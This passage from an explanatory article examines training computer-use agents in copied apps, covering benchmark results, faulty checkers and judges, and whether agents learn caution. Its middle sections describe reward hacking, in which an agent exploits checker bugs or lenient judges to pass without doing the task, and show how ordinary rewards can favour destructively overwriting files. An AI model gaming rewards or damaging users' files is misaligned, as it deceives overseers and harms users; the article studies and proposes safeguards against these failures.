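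Results on ScaleWoB's own benchmark suggest that tasks in copied software can be hard for agents. The five agents completed 27.9% of the tasks on average, while people completed 92.1%. The agents averaged 69.4% on AndroidWorld. To check whether the results held in real apps, Liu and colleagues ran the agents on 20 similar tasks in 17 of them and found that the agents ranked in the same order.

Five agents would fall into the same order by chance only once in 120, so the agreement probably isn't a coincidence. But their scores in the copies ranged from 9% to 43%, and even a fairly crude copy might put agents that far apart in the right order. The ranking also doesn't show that an agent would learn the right habits in these apps, and Liu and colleagues leave training for later work.

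### When the checker is wrong

A checker that passes failed attempts is more dangerous in training than in a benchmark, because the agent practises against it thousands of times and can learn to exploit its mistakes. Earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted is called reward hacking. An agent can exploit a bug in a program just as it can exploit a learned simulator's false predictions.

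CUA-Gym tries to prevent this by dividing the work between two agents. The first prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task completed. The second writes the checker from the task description and the two machines, but can't see the scripts that prepared them. Wang and colleagues argue that a single agent doing both jobs would tend to check whether its own construction steps had been repeated rather than whether the task was done. The two agents revise their work until the checker can distinguish the completed machine from the starting one. Several language-model votes then check for problems such as unclear instructions and opportunities to cheat.

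However, telling two machines apart is a fairly weak test. In the budget task, a checker that looks only for a file called "Budget 2026" would tell them apart, but it would also pass an agent that had overwritten last year's file. Testing the checker on a third machine, where someone had deliberately made that mistake, would expose the fault.

The measured error rates vary widely. In GUI-Genesis, the vision-language judge was still far more lenient than the reward code after training, passing 71.8% of the best agent's attempts in the copies compared with the code's 49.0%. Most of the gap is probably false passes by the judge, but faulty reward code could explain some of it. The 17% of copies that failed their checks isn't an error rate for the code either, because a broken page or a bad test script could also make a copy fail.

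CUA-Universe's judge did much better when checked against human annotators. Of 480 attempts it had accepted, they rated 475 fully successful and five partly successful. Of 480 it had rejected, they rated 25 fully successful. This judge also received the output of text commands and evidence about exported files, which may explain some of its accuracy.

These figures come from attempts by an agent that hadn't trained against the judge, and such training could make false passes much more common. Human reviewers may also miss damage that the recorded attempt doesn't show, such as a change to a file that nobody opened. The published agreement rates therefore don't establish how safe these checkers would be as training rewards.

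### Can an agent learn caution where every mistake is reversible?

In a copy, an agent can send a hundred emails to the wrong person and nobody receives them. ScaleWoB includes a task in which the agent adds €100 to a wallet in an imitation hotel-booking app, which would be expensive to practise for real. Copies therefore let an agent try irreversible actions and observe their results, though it may not learn to be careful.

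Resetting the software after each attempt needn't teach an agent to be careless, because the agent can't use the reset to rescue a failed task. How careful it becomes depends on whether losing a file lowers its reward more than an ordinary failure does.

In a hypothetical set of budget tasks, saving immediately overwrites last year's file 10% of the time and otherwise succeeds. Checking the file's full name first always succeeds but takes two extra steps, each of which reduces the reward by 0.06.

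| Strategy | Expected reward if an overwrite earns 0 | Expected reward if an overwrite earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Save immediately | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80 |
| Check the name first | 1 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.88 | 0.88 |

With the ordinary reward, training favours saving immediately, even though doing so destroys one file in ten. Here, any penalty greater than 0.2 for an overwrite reverses that preference, but the penalty would have to be larger if overwrites were rarer.

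Copies suit such penalties because a program can inspect everything that changed. CUA-Gym's web apps can list the differences between the state before and after an action. A checker could compare that list with the changes the task requires and subtract reward for any others, such as a second email or a deleted contact.

Even then, the agent might learn only the dangers that the copy's author included. If the copy always shows a warning before it replaces a file, the agent may come to rely on the warning and, in a program that doesn't show one, save without checking.

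It is an open question whether caution learned in a copy carries over to real software. The main results for GUI-Genesis, CUA-Gym, CUA-Universe and MintAct measure how well agents complete tasks, so they provide no direct evidence on this. Researchers could test it by training two agents in the same copies, penalising only one for damage, and comparing how often each makes unwanted changes in real programs.
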